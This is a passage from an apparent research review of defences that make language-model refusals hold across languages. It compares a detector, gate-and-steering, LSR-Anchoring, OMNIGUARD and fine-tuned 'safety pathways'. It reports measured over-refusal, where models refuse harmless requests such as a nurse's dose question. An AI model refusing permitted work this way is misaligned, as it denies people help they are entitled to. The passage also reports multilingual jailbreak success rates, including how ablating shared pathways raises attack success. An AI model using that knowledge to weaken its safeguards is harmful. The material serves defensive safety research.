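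The average is a poor measure of how the detector handles harmless requests, because five of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy was 84–87% on those five and 71–73% on the two that also contain harmless text. If about half of the text in those two sets is harmless, and the detector catches 85% of the harmful text, it must wrongly flag roughly 40% of the harmless text. These two sets contain toxic comments rather than requests to a chatbot, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often users would be refused.

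Aziz and colleagues retrained this detector on their own data, using the same target-language examples they used for their gate. The ten-dimensional gate did about as well as the detector or better, especially on Qwen.

Verma and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for closed models because it needs internal activations. Outside researchers and customers can't access those activations, but the model's developer can and could run such a detector.

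### Training the shared parts of the model

A developer can also change the weights, so the model needs no intervention while it runs. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of the feed-forward networks that support refusal in several languages and trained only the weights connected to them.

For each language, they found neurons that contribute strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one affected the other. They call these chains "safety pathways", and a pathway is shared if it appears in both English and another language.

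The researchers tested the shared pathways by replacing the activations in them with averages from harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the attack success rate on translated AdvBench prompts from 32.5% to 91.7%, while the same change to random pathways had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Refusal in these languages therefore depends partly on components that also support refusal in English.

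Miao and colleagues then trained the English pathways, including the shared parts, on harmful requests paired with safe answers in English and other languages. This changed only 0.46–0.71% of each model's parameters. In Llama, the average attack success rate on MultiJail across five languages fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, and the rate in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 5.7%.

The choice of pathways mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. Across a larger set of languages, training the chosen pathways lowered Llama's rate from 31.9% to 5.0%, and training an equal number of random ones lowered it to 9.0%. In Gemma, the chosen pathways lowered the rate from 10.9% to 2.5%, but random ones lowered it only to 9.6%. In Qwen3, the chosen pathways lowered it from 28.1% to 8.3%, and random ones only to 26.9%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, did as well as the chosen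 pathways in Gemma and nearly as well in Llama, at 5.9%, but it lowered the rate only to 24.9% in Qwen3.

Some of the improvement carries over to languages outside the training data. When the researchers left out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time and tested Gemma on the missing language, its average rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Training on English alone also cut Gemma's rate, from 12.3% to 3.9%. It apparently raised Qwen3's rate from 15.2% to 23.4%, although another table in the paper lists a starting rate of 28.1% for a slightly different set of languages. English-only training may work for some models, but this evidence is too inconsistent to rely on.

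It is uncertain how often the repair makes models refuse harmless requests in the languages that most need it. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. XSTest is in English, and the paper does not mention translating it. The models rarely refused multilingual exam questions, but few exam questions resemble harmful requests. The safety scores are also less certain outside English. GPT-4o, which judged the replies, agreed with Llama-Guard-3 on 97% of English replies but only 65% of Swahili ones.

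### What each method requires

The methods differ in how much they ask of someone who wants to protect users of a particular language.

| Method | Data in the target language | Access to the model | Measured cost in harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and steering, high-resource data only | None | Activations, which it also changes | 9.9% → 10.1% on average, but Llama became less safe |
| Gate and steering, with examples | 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts | Activations, which it also changes | 9.9% → 12.7% on average |
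| LSR-Anchoring | None | Activations, which it also changes | 0–50% after steering on Qwen at the highest strength, 96–100% on Llama-3-8B |
| OMNIGUARD | None for unseen languages, though translated examples in many others | Activations, which it only reads | No separate rate in its main accuracy results |
| Shared safety pathways | Translated harmful requests and safe answers; some transfer without them | Weights, which it changes | On English XSTest: −0.4 points in Gemma, −2.4 in Llama, +4.0 in Qwen3 |

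For a developer with little data in a language, the gate with 32 examples per class is the best supported of these options. It takes little compute, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts were measured separately in the languages concerned. If the model still answers flagged prompts, as Qwen often does, blocking them is likely to work better than pushing the model harder toward refusal. Training is a better choice when good translations are available, and LASA's results in Swahili suggest that it can help even in a language missing from the training data.

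The 64 examples also need to represent what people ask. Aziz and colleagues drew theirs from the same collection as their test prompts, so the cut-off suited the test unusually well. Native speakers should supply harmless requests about medicines, weapons in the news or computer security alongside the harmful ones. If the harmless examples are all requests for recipes and poems, the cut-off could do well in testing and still make the model refuse a nurse who asks in Amharic about a dangerous dose.
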